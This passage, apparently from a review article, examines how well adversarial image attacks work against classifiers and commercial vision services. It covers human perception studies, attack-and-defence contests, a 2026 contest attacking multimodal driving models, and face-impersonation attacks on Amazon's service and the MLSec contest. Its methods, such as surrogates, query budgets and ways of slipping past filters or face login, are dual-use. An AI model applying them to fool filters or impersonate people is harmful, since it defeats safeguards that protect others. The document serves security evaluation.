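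In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. Poor image quality alone would not push them towards one particular label, so the perturbation must have contained something that influenced their choice.

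These results are for brief glimpses, but a moderator or a customer can look for as long as they like. Elsayed and colleagues state that their perturbations generally did not change which class people saw when they had no time limit. They support this with printed examples that readers can check and a survey of 13 people about one spider picture. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people online on pictures of cats and dogs, also with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for the controls. Most people still recognised the animal at 32 steps, but the perturbation caused some extra errors.

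### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to a picture. They ran eight experiments with a total of 1,800 online participants. Most of the experiments used published fooling images, such as a pattern of red lines that a network labels "baseball", and three used altered digits, photographs or 3D objects. In nearly every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images.

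Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and objected to this way of counting. Participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. Anyone who matched the machine at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed.

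| Pictures | Labels to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same fooling images | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct. Zhou and Firestone show that people's guesses are related to the machine's labels, and Dujmović and colleagues show that the relation is mostly weak. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

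Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments with fooling images. When the alternative labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time across ten such pictures. When the alternatives were also tempting, they chose it 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. For example, the choices for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano. Agreement also depended on the pictures used. It was well above chance for the most convincing fooling image of each category and below chance for the least convincing. For newly made images that looked like television static, it was no better than chance.

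Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. In one experiment, they offered the machine's first and second choices instead of a random alternative, and people preferred the first on 62% of trials. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the machine's second choice isn't necessarily the one most tempting to a person. But they chose their own alternatives subjectively and meant them to be hard, so 28.5% agreement isn't typical either. On balance, the evidence favours Dujmović and colleagues' view that people made educated guesses from colours and shapes.

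Neither side shows that people misread altered photographs. In the digit experiment, participants could not choose the original digit, so they had to say what else it resembled. Someone who guesses that a machine labelled a picture of a subway train as a milk can can still see the train. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known panda picture, where the perturbation changes every pixel slightly.

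### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, the range most relevant to attacks on vision services. In each of three experiments, almost 400 online participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. They had to answer a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?", even when the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. In the strictest version, one image was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants answered a question about each label in turn.

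People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured, and this preference grew with the size of the perturbation. With a perturbation of 2 steps, people chose it on 52% of trials in that version of the test, while a network outside the ensemble chose it on 85.3%. The researchers found no evidence that more visible changes, as measured by structural similarity, had a stronger influence. All seven researchers from the 2018 experiment took part in this one, so it is not an independent replication.

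People could show a 52% preference in a forced comparison and still recognise almost every picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single adversarial images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16/255. This is the best direct support for the usual assumption that people can generally still tell what the picture shows at this level, although the noise may be plainly visible, particularly on smooth surfaces.

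The evidence covers only broad categories. Both teams merged ImageNet's many dog breeds into "dog", because ordinary participants may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever. Their results don't show whether people could still tell a tabby from a Persian cat after an attack that swaps the two labels. They also don't cover the heavier edits from section 4, such as image fusion.

Human errors also matter more when an attack rarely works. Suppose people misread 5% of the altered pictures in a test, and these all count as successes. No longer counting them as successes would lower a success rate of 90% to 85%, but a rate of 7% to 2%. Mao and colleagues measured a rate of about 7% on Amazon's service when the attack was limited to 25 steps, so a check with human raters could have changed that result substantially.

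## What have contests with hidden classifiers measured?

In most tests described so far, the researchers who proposed an attack also chose the targets and the rule for success. A contest separates these roles. Independent teams write attacks and defences (here, classifiers built to resist attack), and an organiser runs them against each other on pictures that neither side has seen. Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the first contest below, think this simulates real security much better than a test by a defence's own inventors, though it is less conclusive than a proof.

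In all five contests, attackers had to fool at least one classifier they could not inspect.

| Contest | Final test images | Change allowed | Feedback while making an image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 5,000 | L∞ of 4 to 16/255 | None | 5 seconds |
| CAAD 2018, online | – | L∞ of 32/255 | None | 1 second |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018 | 500 | No limit, but a smaller L2 norm scores better | 1,000 queries, label only | 90 seconds |
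| Alibaba and Tsinghua 2021 | 5,000 | No limit, but people grade the quality | None | – |
| CVPR 2026 workshop | 200 scenes of six images | No limit, but similarity to the original counts | None for the hidden model | – |

### Every attack against every defence

Google Brain ran the 2017 contest for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). The organisers collected 6,000 new pictures that fitted ImageNet's categories, had a classifier propose labels and checked them by hand. They released 1,000 pictures for development and kept 5,000 secret. Teams submitted programs. For each batch of 100 pictures, the organisers drew a budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, gave it to the attack program, and clipped any change that exceeded it.

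The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images, and a targeted attack earned a point each time a defence gave the chosen label. A defence earned a point for each correct label. Each score was the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

This invented example tests two untargeted attacks against two defences, using 100 pictures. The four central cells show how many pictures each attack caused each defence to misclassify.

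| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Attack's score | Attack's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 35 | 18.5% | 2% |
| Attack B | 60 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Defence's score | 69% | 62.5% | | |
| Defence's worst case | 40% | 60% | | |

Defence 1 wins, although attack B fools it on most pictures. If eight more teams submitted copies of attack A, defence 1's score would rise to 92.2% with no improvement in the defence, and its worst-case score would still be 40%.

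The real results show the same gap. Kurakin and colleagues calculated the worst cases after the contest, and these did not affect the ranking.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

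No defence did better against the attack that hurt it most than the defence in 24th place did. The point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores, so an attack that fools TSAIL's defence on 88.2% of pictures lowers its average by only about 0.6 percentage points (88.2/145). Many of the other attacks were targeted, a type Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, also won both attack tracks with the momentum method from section 2. Its untargeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, but only 13.6% against the defence that resisted it best. Sangxia Huang came second, with an average of 77.7% and a worst case of 34.1%. The fast gradient sign method, the organisers' best untargeted baseline, averaged 34.6%.

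TSAIL's targeted attack scored 40.2%, but this does not reflect a high rate of targeted transfer. The team had found no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked widely used public networks directly. According to Sharma and colleagues, it picked networks that the defenders were likely to use, and most defenders did. Many components of the hidden classifiers were therefore public. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

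Researchers still use the 1,000 released pictures as test images in 2026, and recent work on multimodal models, such as *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), cites the contest. A common set makes results easier to compare. But the organisers collected new pictures so that contestants could not tune their programs to familiar ones, and after nine years in public these pictures no longer prevent such tuning.

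### A second contest with published entries

The leading 2017 teams published their code, and contestants could build on it in the online Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018. The rules were nearly the same, but the limit on pixel changes was 32/255 and known in advance, and programs had to run about five times as fast, on a better graphics card. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks and came third in defence.

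Sharma and colleagues first entered TSAIL's untargeted attack in a development round, with seven steps instead of ten to meet the time limit, and placed seventh. They then switched to a trained generator, a network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. A team called iwiwi had come fourth with this approach in 2017. It suits a strict time limit because almost all the computation happens during training, before the contest starts. Sharma and colleagues used a generator trained to produce perturbations of up to 16/255 and doubled its output.

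They tested the attacks on the 1,000 released pictures from 2017. The table gives the error rates of the two best 2017 defences and of NASNet, an ordinary network that neither of the stronger attacks had used.

| Attack | TSAIL's defence | iyswim's defence | NASNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one surrogate | 18.6% | 14.6% | 33.9% |
| TSAIL's attack, seven steps | 69.9% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
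| Trained generator | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

A year after the 2017 contest, an attack fooled the winning defence on every picture. The comparison with 2017 is not quite fair, because the attack's budget was twice the old maximum. The generator had also trained against some of the networks inside both defences, though its result on NASNet shows that it didn't depend on this.

Classifiers mostly labelled the generator's images "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the original showed. Sharma and colleagues used this in their own defence, which returned the second label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first. This raised its accuracy against their generator from 23.8% to 42.0%, but they acknowledge that it worked only because they knew the attack. A service with this rule would mislabel every real jigsaw puzzle.

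For the targeted track, they blurred each gradient before taking a step, which spreads the change over neighbouring pixels. They combined this with the random resizing described in section 2. In their ten-step tests, the combination made NASNet assign the chosen label to 45.9% of pictures, compared with 0.12% for TSAIL's method. Random resizing alone reached 71.5% after 1,000 steps but less than 1% after ten. Because the contest limited running time, it rewarded speed as well as strength. Someone trying to get a single picture past a filter has no such limit and could run all 1,000 steps.

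### A thousand queries per image

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for another contest, that the 2017 format was too easy on defenders. Attack programs that cannot query a model have to produce images that work against as many models as possible, and such images are much easier to resist than an attack on one particular model. Their contest therefore allowed 1,000 queries per image, each answered with a label but no score. To save computing time, it used pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 categories.

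The scoring also changed, from counting errors to measuring how large a change the attacker needs. Suppose the five best untargeted attacks fool a defence on a given picture with L2 changes of 3.1, 2.4, 5.0, 2.9 and 4.2. The defence scores 2.4 for that picture, the smallest of the five, and its overall score is the median over all pictures. If it mislabels the unaltered picture, it scores zero for that picture, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*. This is stricter than the 2017 average, because the best attack on each picture decides the result. But because the overall score is a median, a defence that is fooled by the slightest change on 40% of pictures can still score well.

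An attack's score is the median change it needs against the five best defences, so lower is better. The best score on the leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* is 1.600. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as the size of the scores suggests, this is a root-mean-square change of about 3.7 steps out of 255.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the report on the results, describe the leading entries. Petuum-CMU won the defence track and the targeted track, and JeromeR won the untargeted track. All the teams in the top three places of the attack tracks used surrogates:

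- Petuum-CMU made images on its own adversarially trained networks. Its published procedure tries only three candidates per picture on the target and keeps the one with the smallest change that works.
- JeromeR also took directions from surrogates, then used queries to find how far to move in each direction, and refined the best result with the Boundary Attack. Surrogates with adversarial training gave better directions.
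- The team csy530216, second in the untargeted track, searched over 300 numbers instead of 12,288 by enlarging a coarse pattern to cover the middle of the picture.
- Brunner and Diehl came second in the targeted track with the method of *Guessing Smart*, using two networks supplied by the organisers as surrogates.

When JeromeR's targeted attack found no adversarial image, it returned an ordinary training picture of the target class. The rules allowed this because scoring depended only on distance, but such a picture isn't adversarial, since people would agree with its label.

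With 1,000 queries, the winning untargeted attacks came much closer to white-box attacks than the baselines had. Brendel and colleagues show the smallest changes found for three pictures. They judge two of these changes clearly visible but too small to affect people, and the third hard to see. They conclude that a deployed system isn't safe just because it hides its internals or limits queries.

Two rules make it harder to apply this conclusion to a commercial service. Each classifier had to be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same image, and stateless, ignoring earlier images. The organisers wanted to stop a program from memorising the unaltered picture and giving its label to every later variant, but the rules also excluded legitimate defences. The 2017 runner-up's defence resized each picture at random, so it would have broken the first rule. A provider that looks for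 long series of near-identical uploads would break the second. The contest therefore shows what an attacker can achieve with 1,000 queries against a service that answers consistently and does not compare each image with earlier ones.

### No limit on the change

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that real attackers have no reason to limit how much they change each pixel. Their contest, organised by Alibaba and Tsinghua University, set no such limit. They chose 15 photographs from each ImageNet category, all of which the target models labelled correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. After the first stage, they replaced the three hidden models with three more powerful ones to test whether attacks transferred to other models. Padding and blurring the images before classification made the attack harder.

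In the first two stages, a program calculated the score:

score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2(d − 0.2))

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of the altered pictures with those of the originals and measures how natural the set looks. Values above 200 count as 200. The other quantity, d, is the LPIPS distance from section 5, limited to between 0.2 and 0.7, so differences below 0.2 do not lower the score. An attack with a success rate of 80%, an FID of 20 and a d of 0.3 scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.949 × 0.894 ≈ 68. Without the factor based on d, contestants could have submitted completely different pictures already known to fool classifiers.

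In the final stage, the organisers ran the finalists' programs on 5,000 private pictures and showed each successful image to five people, next to its original. If a majority thought the content had changed, the image earned nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on the average of five quality grades. This check took up to 25,000 judgements per finalist, and most studies omit it (section 5).

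The table covers three of the top five teams. The teams reported success rates or average grades, and the missing figures are calculated from these and the final scores. The average grade is out of 5 and counts images with changed content as zero.

| Team | Place | Success rate in the final | Average grade | Final score (maximum 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 1 | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
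| Advers | 4 | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 5 | 78% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

Advers would have ranked well ahead of AdvRandom if only errors had been counted, but the human grades reversed that order. This suggests that the rankings of earlier contests might also have changed if people had judged the images. However, the raters could see the original, so they knew what the picture was supposed to show. They thought the content had not changed, but someone who saw only the altered image might not have recognised it.

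AdvRandom combined momentum with random resizing and averaging over shifts. Its main addition was to choose a budget for each picture. It tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 steps in turn and stopped once a set of networks it had not used to compute the change gave the correct label a probability below 1%. Pictures on which the networks were easily fooled therefore received only faint noise. GoodAdv, which came second, mostly altered fine detail, to which people are less sensitive.

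Although any change was allowed, the best entries made no large visible edits such as adding stickers or new colours. Advers tried several kinds of attack and returned to L∞ noise, limited to 32/255, because it scored best. Fangzheng00 used a limit of 16. The lack of large visible edits was predictable because the contest scored images by their closeness to the original. Its results are therefore little guide to how well such edits work as attacks.

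### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Few recent contests have used hidden image classifiers. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes a contest that gave contestants the model and used particle-physics data. The closest successor was held in spring 2026 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* that 54 teams attacked multimodal models that answer questions about driving scenes, each shown in six camera images.

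In the first phase, contestants knew the target, a model called DriveLM-Agent. In the second, the score was the average for DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, Dolphins. Teams could alter the images and add text to the end of a question. For each question, the score was

(100 − correctness of the answer) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ

A language model graded the correctness of the answer from 0 to 100, and n was the number of characters added. Ten extra characters therefore reduced the score by almost 10%, and several leading teams did not change the questions.

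The rankings changed a good deal between the phases. The team in first place after the first phase fell to fifth in the final ranking, and the team in 18th rose to second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success against a known model did not guarantee the same rank against a hidden one. That is probably right, but other factors may also have affected the ranking. The second phase had new scenes and gave teams time to improve their methods, and the organisers disqualified two high-ranking teams for missing reports.

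The scores are hard to interpret. The best score rose from 56.81 to 76.63 in the phase that was supposed to be harder. Unaltered images also earn points whenever the model answers badly, so part of the increase may reflect weaker answers from Dolphins. The winning team, MR-CAS, blurred parts of the images and added distracting characters. The scoring formula involves no human judgement, and such visible text is allowed as long as the computed similarity stays high.

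### From a ranking to security

Someone choosing a defence for a real service needs to know its worst-case accuracy, which takes in every permitted change (section 4) and not just the attacks that teams happened to submit. A contest's results are related to this figure as follows:

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy against the strongest submitted attack ≤ average accuracy

For TSAIL's 2017 defence, the second and third terms are 11.8% and 95.3%. The contest therefore shows that the defence's worst-case accuracy was at most 11.8%, but sets no lower limit. Worst-case accuracy could be zero for all 107 defences and still be consistent with every result. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, is also only an upper limit, because the teams wrote their attacks without seeing that defence.

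An attacker who adapts can do better in several ways. They can study the defence once it is published. Sharma and colleagues cite later work showing that neither of the two best 2017 defences withstands an attacker with white-box access. The attacker can also use whichever published attack works best against the target. If they can see the service's replies too, they can try every published attack on the same picture and need only one to succeed.

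Kurakin and colleagues interpreted the 95% more hopefully, concluding that practical applications may be able to become reasonably robust against attackers with only black-box access. Their conclusion is fair for an attacker who has one attempt, cannot query the service and knows nothing about its defence, but it doesn't extend to a public service that anyone can query.

The attack rankings don't carry over to commercial services either. TSAIL's 78.2% is an average over classifiers that other contestants built for ImageNet's categories, often from public networks that the attack had used as surrogates. Attacks are likely to transfer less well to a commercial service, which has its own training data and labels (section 2).

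## What happened when contestants attacked a live service?

On October 24, 2018, on a stage in Shanghai, a team called IYSWIM used an altered picture of the evening's host, Jiang Changjian, to make Amazon's celebrity recognition service identify him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The attack took place at GeekPwn, a hacking contest founded by the head of the security company KEEN. The main account is a press release by the organiser, GeekPwn (2018). According to the release, the attack won the team the event, which was a live version of the CAAD contest in section 6.

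In an earlier round, six teams attacked each other's classifiers instead of a commercial service. They met at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2018 and were paired at random, according to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018). TSAIL won that round but came third in Shanghai.

The Shanghai winners were experienced. GeekPwn names two members, Yuxin Wu of Facebook AI Research and Cihang Xie, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. Both were also on the team that won the defence track of the online CAAD contest, and Xie was the first author of the paper that introduced random resizing (section 2).

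According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, a news report from the next day, the team fooled Amazon's service in 20 minutes and was the only one to complete all three tasks. The other two tasks were to make AI systems label a spacecraft as a stone and accept missiles as safe objects. Five other teams made about 90 attempts without success. Yicai Global gives IYSWIM six members instead of two, perhaps by confusing them with the six teams that won prizes. Neither account includes a comment from Amazon.

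Wu told Yicai Global that he had prepared with code he found online for FaceNet, a face recognition network from Google. Networks of this type turn a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two photographs of the same person should give similar lists, and photographs of different people should give different ones. With such a network f as the surrogate, the usual way to impersonate someone is to look for an image x′ as follows:

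minimise ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖₂, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph of the host and t is a photograph of Schwarzenegger. The attacker follows the gradient as in section 2, but towards another face instead of another label. Neither account describes the team's calculation, so it may have differed from this.

A copy of Wu's homepage describes a black-box attack on Amazon's and Microsoft's public face recognition services as the first successful attack of its kind. That claim is doubtful if it covers all commercial face recognition, because Brendel and colleagues had already made Clarifai's celebrity model return wrong names in 2017. It may be true of attacks that make a service return a name the attacker chose.

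### What one success can prove

In the stage attack, at least one altered picture of Jiang made Amazon's service return a particular wrong name, which proves that this was possible that day. The success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many pictures the team tried.

An audience that sees one successful picture can't tell whether the attack method works on 5% of pictures or 90%. Even at 5%, a team that tries 45 pictures will find at least one that works 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90% of the time. The 20 minutes don't rule out this kind of selection, because they allow 2,400 queries at half a second per reply, and the team could have prepared images beforehand.

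The other teams' 90 failed attempts are the closest thing to a total from which to estimate a success rate. If all 90 had been independent and aimed at Amazon's service, a success rate above about 3% per attempt would be unlikely for those teams. But Yicai Global doesn't report how many attempts were made at each of the three tasks, and attempts that repeat a failed method aren't independent. The failures are also weak evidence about IYSWIM, whose method may have been better.

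Kim and Woo's genetic attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against the same Amazon function (section 3), but it only had to make recognition fail, which is easier than making the function return a chosen name. The single stage success is therefore compatible with attacks often making recognition fail but very rarely achieving impersonation.

A controlled test would also have recorded Amazon's result for the unaltered picture and for a copy with random noise of the same strength as the attack. If the service's list of celebrities did not include Jiang, the correct result for the unaltered picture was no match, and the attack had no correct name to replace. The two accounts don't give the size of the change, so the stage result can't be compared with tests that used a fixed ε.

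The result applies to the service in October 2018, and Amazon may have replaced the model since. Keeping the original image file would let a later researcher test whether it still fools the service, but even if it doesn't, a newly made adversarial image might.

### A road-sign classifier with a speed limit

InformatiCup is a yearly computing contest for students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *InformatiCup Competition 2019* (Soll, 2019) describes a contest in which many teams attacked the same classifier of German traffic signs through a web interface. Teams knew which dataset it was trained on, but not its architecture or number of labels. For each image they submitted, they received the top five labels with scores, and each team could send up to 60 requests a minute.

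Teams had to produce fooling images, which mean nothing to people, for at least five different signs, each with a score of at least 90%. If the scores add up to 1, the classifier must give the sign at least nine times the probability of all other labels together, so an image just across a decision boundary would not qualify. But teams could choose any five signs, so when a sign never appeared among the top five labels, they could pursue one that did.

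Of 46 registered teams, 30 submitted a working program. To make the classifier hard to fool, the organisers had kept it very small, with a single layer, and trained it to put plain colours, random circles and random noise in a separate hidden category. Before the contest they sent it 38 test images, ten of them random noise, and it classified none as a traffic sign.

That check measured average-case robustness (section 4). Even if the 38 images had been a random sample, finding no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.6%, at 95% confidence. The students deliberately searched for errors, and 30 teams succeeded. But the target classified only about 85% of real signs correctly, so the contest is poor evidence about a well-trained commercial model.

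The three best teams used quite different methods.

- The winners trained a substitute model on the interface's replies and the public pictures, as Papernot and colleagues had done, then adapted published attacks to the substitute.
- The team in second place divided a starting image, such as a black square, into blocks. For each block in random order, its program tried different colours and kept the one that gave the chosen sign the highest score. The team also built a substitute, starting with 1,000 pictures, and attacked it with the momentum method.
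- The team in third place changed an image at random and kept the better versions. Its program could recolour pixels, draw circles, rectangles or symmetrical polygons, or stain a grid of blocks with faint colours. This is a genetic algorithm without the step that combines two images.

If the block method is used on a hypothetical image of 64 by 64 pixels, divided into 64 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, trying eight colours in each block takes 64 × 8 = 512 queries per pass. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would allow a finer pattern but need 2,048 queries. The search also has to start again for every new image, whereas a finished substitute can produce any number of images without further queries. Building the substitute takes 8,000 queries if a team collects replies for 1,000 pictures and doubles the set three times, as in section 2. From the sixteenth image onwards, the substitute needs fewer queries in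 total than the 512-query search, provided that its images transfer.

The mutation method is the easiest to write and makes no assumptions about the target, but many of its queries test changes that don't help. The contest doesn't show which method was most efficient, because Soll gives no query counts for the entries and the ranking also depended on the jury's grades for theory, code, user manual and presentation.

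At 60 requests a minute, 10,000 queries take about 167 minutes, or 2.8 hours. The table applies the same limit to other attacks.

| Queries | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | One pass of the block method above | 8.5 minutes |
| 8,000 | Substitute training, as above | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | – | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 100,000 | – | 27 hours 47 minutes |
| 1.2 million | Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, average | Almost 14 days |

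*Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) illustrates a label-only attack that tries to make the smallest possible change to an image, at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. Under the InformatiCup limit, an attacker could send 10,000 queries in an afternoon and 100,000 in a little over a day. The limit would stop few patient attackers, and because it applied to each access key, someone with ten keys could go ten times as fast.

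This arithmetic and the methods for learning from replies apply equally to adversarial images, but the teams' success does not. A program that makes a fooling image can change every pixel by any amount, because there is no original content to preserve. Such an image could cause a false alarm, for example by making a car's camera report a sign that isn't there, but it couldn't get a forbidden picture past a filter, because it contains no such picture. The third team's faint stains come closest to an adversarial image, since the program could leave the starting picture visible, though the contest did not require this.

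### Searching with the model in hand

Flagsifier, a task from the 2018 qualifying round of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, sometimes appears alongside these attacks, but it involved no live service because the organisers gave contestants the model file. Hume, in *Winning the DEF CON Quals CTF!*, explains that the classifier could recognise an image of a secret text, the "flag", and that contestants had to recover this text from the model. *DEF CON CTF Qualifier 2018* (BFS, 2018), another team's write-up, lists the task under reverse engineering.

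Hume's search resembled the block method, with letters in place of colours. Each sample image showed 38 handwritten capitals, so he built images from a public collection of such letters and tried to raise the score of the flag's label one position at a time. At first the model gave 1.0 to one label and 0.0 to the rest, so he could not tell whether a new letter had helped. He then changed one word in the model file so that the model returned raw scores instead of probabilities.

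The final search got 26 of the 38 letters right, which was enough for Hume and a teammate to guess the sentence. After the three letters that began every flag, it read "some authentic intelligence is required". Hume spent about four hours on the task.

A customer of a hosted service can't edit the model. If the service rounds its scores to 1.0 and 0.0, an attacker learns little more from them than from a label alone. Flagsifier therefore shows how much easier a search becomes with white-box access, but not how well a vision service resists attack.

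### Passing for someone else

The MCS 2018 face recognition challenge set the same goal as the Shanghai stage attack, but for many faces and with a strict limit on how much each photograph could change. *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Milton, 2018) describes an entry that came 14th of 132 teams. For each attack, contestants received five photographs of one person and five of another, and had to alter the first person's photographs so that a hidden network identified them as the second person. Each altered photograph had to have a structural similarity (section 5) of at least 0.95 to its original.

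Milton trained a substitute model on a million faces supplied by the organisers, then combined momentum with random changes such as cropping, rotation and blurring. If an image fell below the similarity limit after one step, he halved the budget, and if it hadn't changed at all by the end, he doubled it. His final score was 1.404, compared with the organisers' baseline of 1.407 (lower is better).

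The small difference may mean that the attack hardly worked. The hidden network described each face with a list of 512 numbers. Many systems scale these lists to length 1, which makes the distance between two lists √(2 − 2c), where c is 1 for identical faces and about 0 for unrelated ones. Unrelated faces are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.414 apart. If the score is an average distance of this kind, as its size suggests, 1.404 corresponds to c ≈ 0.014, so the altered faces remained almost unrelated to their targets. Whatever the leading teams achieved, finishing 14th among 132 was not evidence of a successful impersonation. Milton blames a late start and a shortage of computing power for the result.

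Contestants in MLSec 2022, a contest announced at DEF CON, had a much easier time. Adversa AI ran the contest's face recognition track with CUJO AI, Microsoft and Robust Intelligence. Adversa AI sells security services for AI systems and invites readers of its contest report to book a demonstration, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such systems are vulnerable.

The facial recognition track ran from August 12 to September 23, according to Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems*. Contestants received headshots of ten celebrities and had to alter each one so that the model would mistake it for each of the other nine people, for a total of 90 attacks. The rules in Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* ranked entries by the model's confidence in the false identities, added up across all attacks, with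 a maximum of 1 for each. Structural similarity to the original photograph affected the ranking only in a tie, but each image needed a similarity of at least 0.5 to count as a success.

Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) gives the results. The similarity column below divides each reported total by 90.

| Entrant | Place | Main method | Confidence (maximum 90) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
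| Alexander Meinke | 1 | Pasted and blended faces, then small square changes | 89.9999 | 0.60 |
| Zhe Zhao's team | 2 | Ensemble of surrogates | 89.9995 | 0.54 |
| Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | 3 | Pasted faces | 89.9983 | 0.64 |
| Jérôme Rony | 4 | One surrogate, many crops | 89.9845 | 0.68 |
| Ryan Reeves | 6 | Face swap, then blending | 89.0298 | 0.59 |

Meinke pasted part of the target's face into the original photograph and blended the two. When the model rejected the result, he used Square Attack, a published query-based attack that changes square regions of an image within a fixed limit. He said he spent several hours on an improvement of 0.0005%.

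Bunzel and Graner also pasted faces, adjusting each face's position, size, rotation and transparency. Their best images took about 200 requests per attack, or some 18,000 for all 90 attacks. Merely succeeding took as few as about 7.7 requests per attack, which would be roughly 700 in total.

Rony relied on transfer. The contest's system cropped the face before recognising it, and he didn't know exactly where, so at each step he averaged over many different crops on his surrogate. Other attackers resize their images at random for the same reason. He needed only a few hundred requests and had the highest similarity of any entrant. Reeves found that changing an image's dimensions alone could raise the model's confidence from 0.50 to 0.99 or more, another case in which resizing affected the answer (section 4).

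Rony finished fourth because he trailed Meinke by 0.015 points out of 90, although his images were clearly closer to the originals. That gap in score would hardly matter to an intruder. A login system admits anyone whose confidence score exceeds its threshold, so an average of 0.9998 is likely to work as well as 0.999999. Fewer attempts and a less suspicious picture would help an intruder more, and by those criteria Rony's entry was probably the best.

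It is also unclear how many of the images were adversarial in the sense of section 1. According to Adversa AI, every contestant except Rony tried to combine two images in one. A person looking at a photograph with Schwarzenegger's features pasted in may well see Schwarzenegger, in which case the model is hardly wrong. The similarity rule can't exclude such images because it averages over the whole picture. Suppose an attacker completely replaces a face that fills 30% of a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. If similarity in the face area falls to 0.2, the average is still 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, well above the required 0.5. The rules did not have people judge whose face they saw.

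Adversa AI concludes that face recognition cannot resist adversarial images. Its contest supports this for one model, which was not a commercial product and had only ten people to tell apart. The organiser built the model and says it had hardened it against attack. Contestants sent it millions of requests in all. Because the contest used 90 attack pairs, its result can be given as a success rate, unlike that of the Shanghai demonstration. Adversa AI's chief technology officer, Eugene Neelou, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that some of the best vendors have little or no security against altered inputs. He based this on the company's work for clients, but outsiders can't check the claim without figures from that work.

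## Are the multimodal models that now describe images harder to fool?

Published tests give no sign that multimodal models are harder to fool. At a budget of 16/255, the best attacks of 2026 make leading models describe the wrong scene for about three pictures in four, without querying them beforehand. In 2016, only 18% of Liu and colleagues' targeted images worked on Clarifai. The two tests used different criteria for success, and attacks have improved since 2016, so the comparison doesn't prove that the newer systems are weaker.

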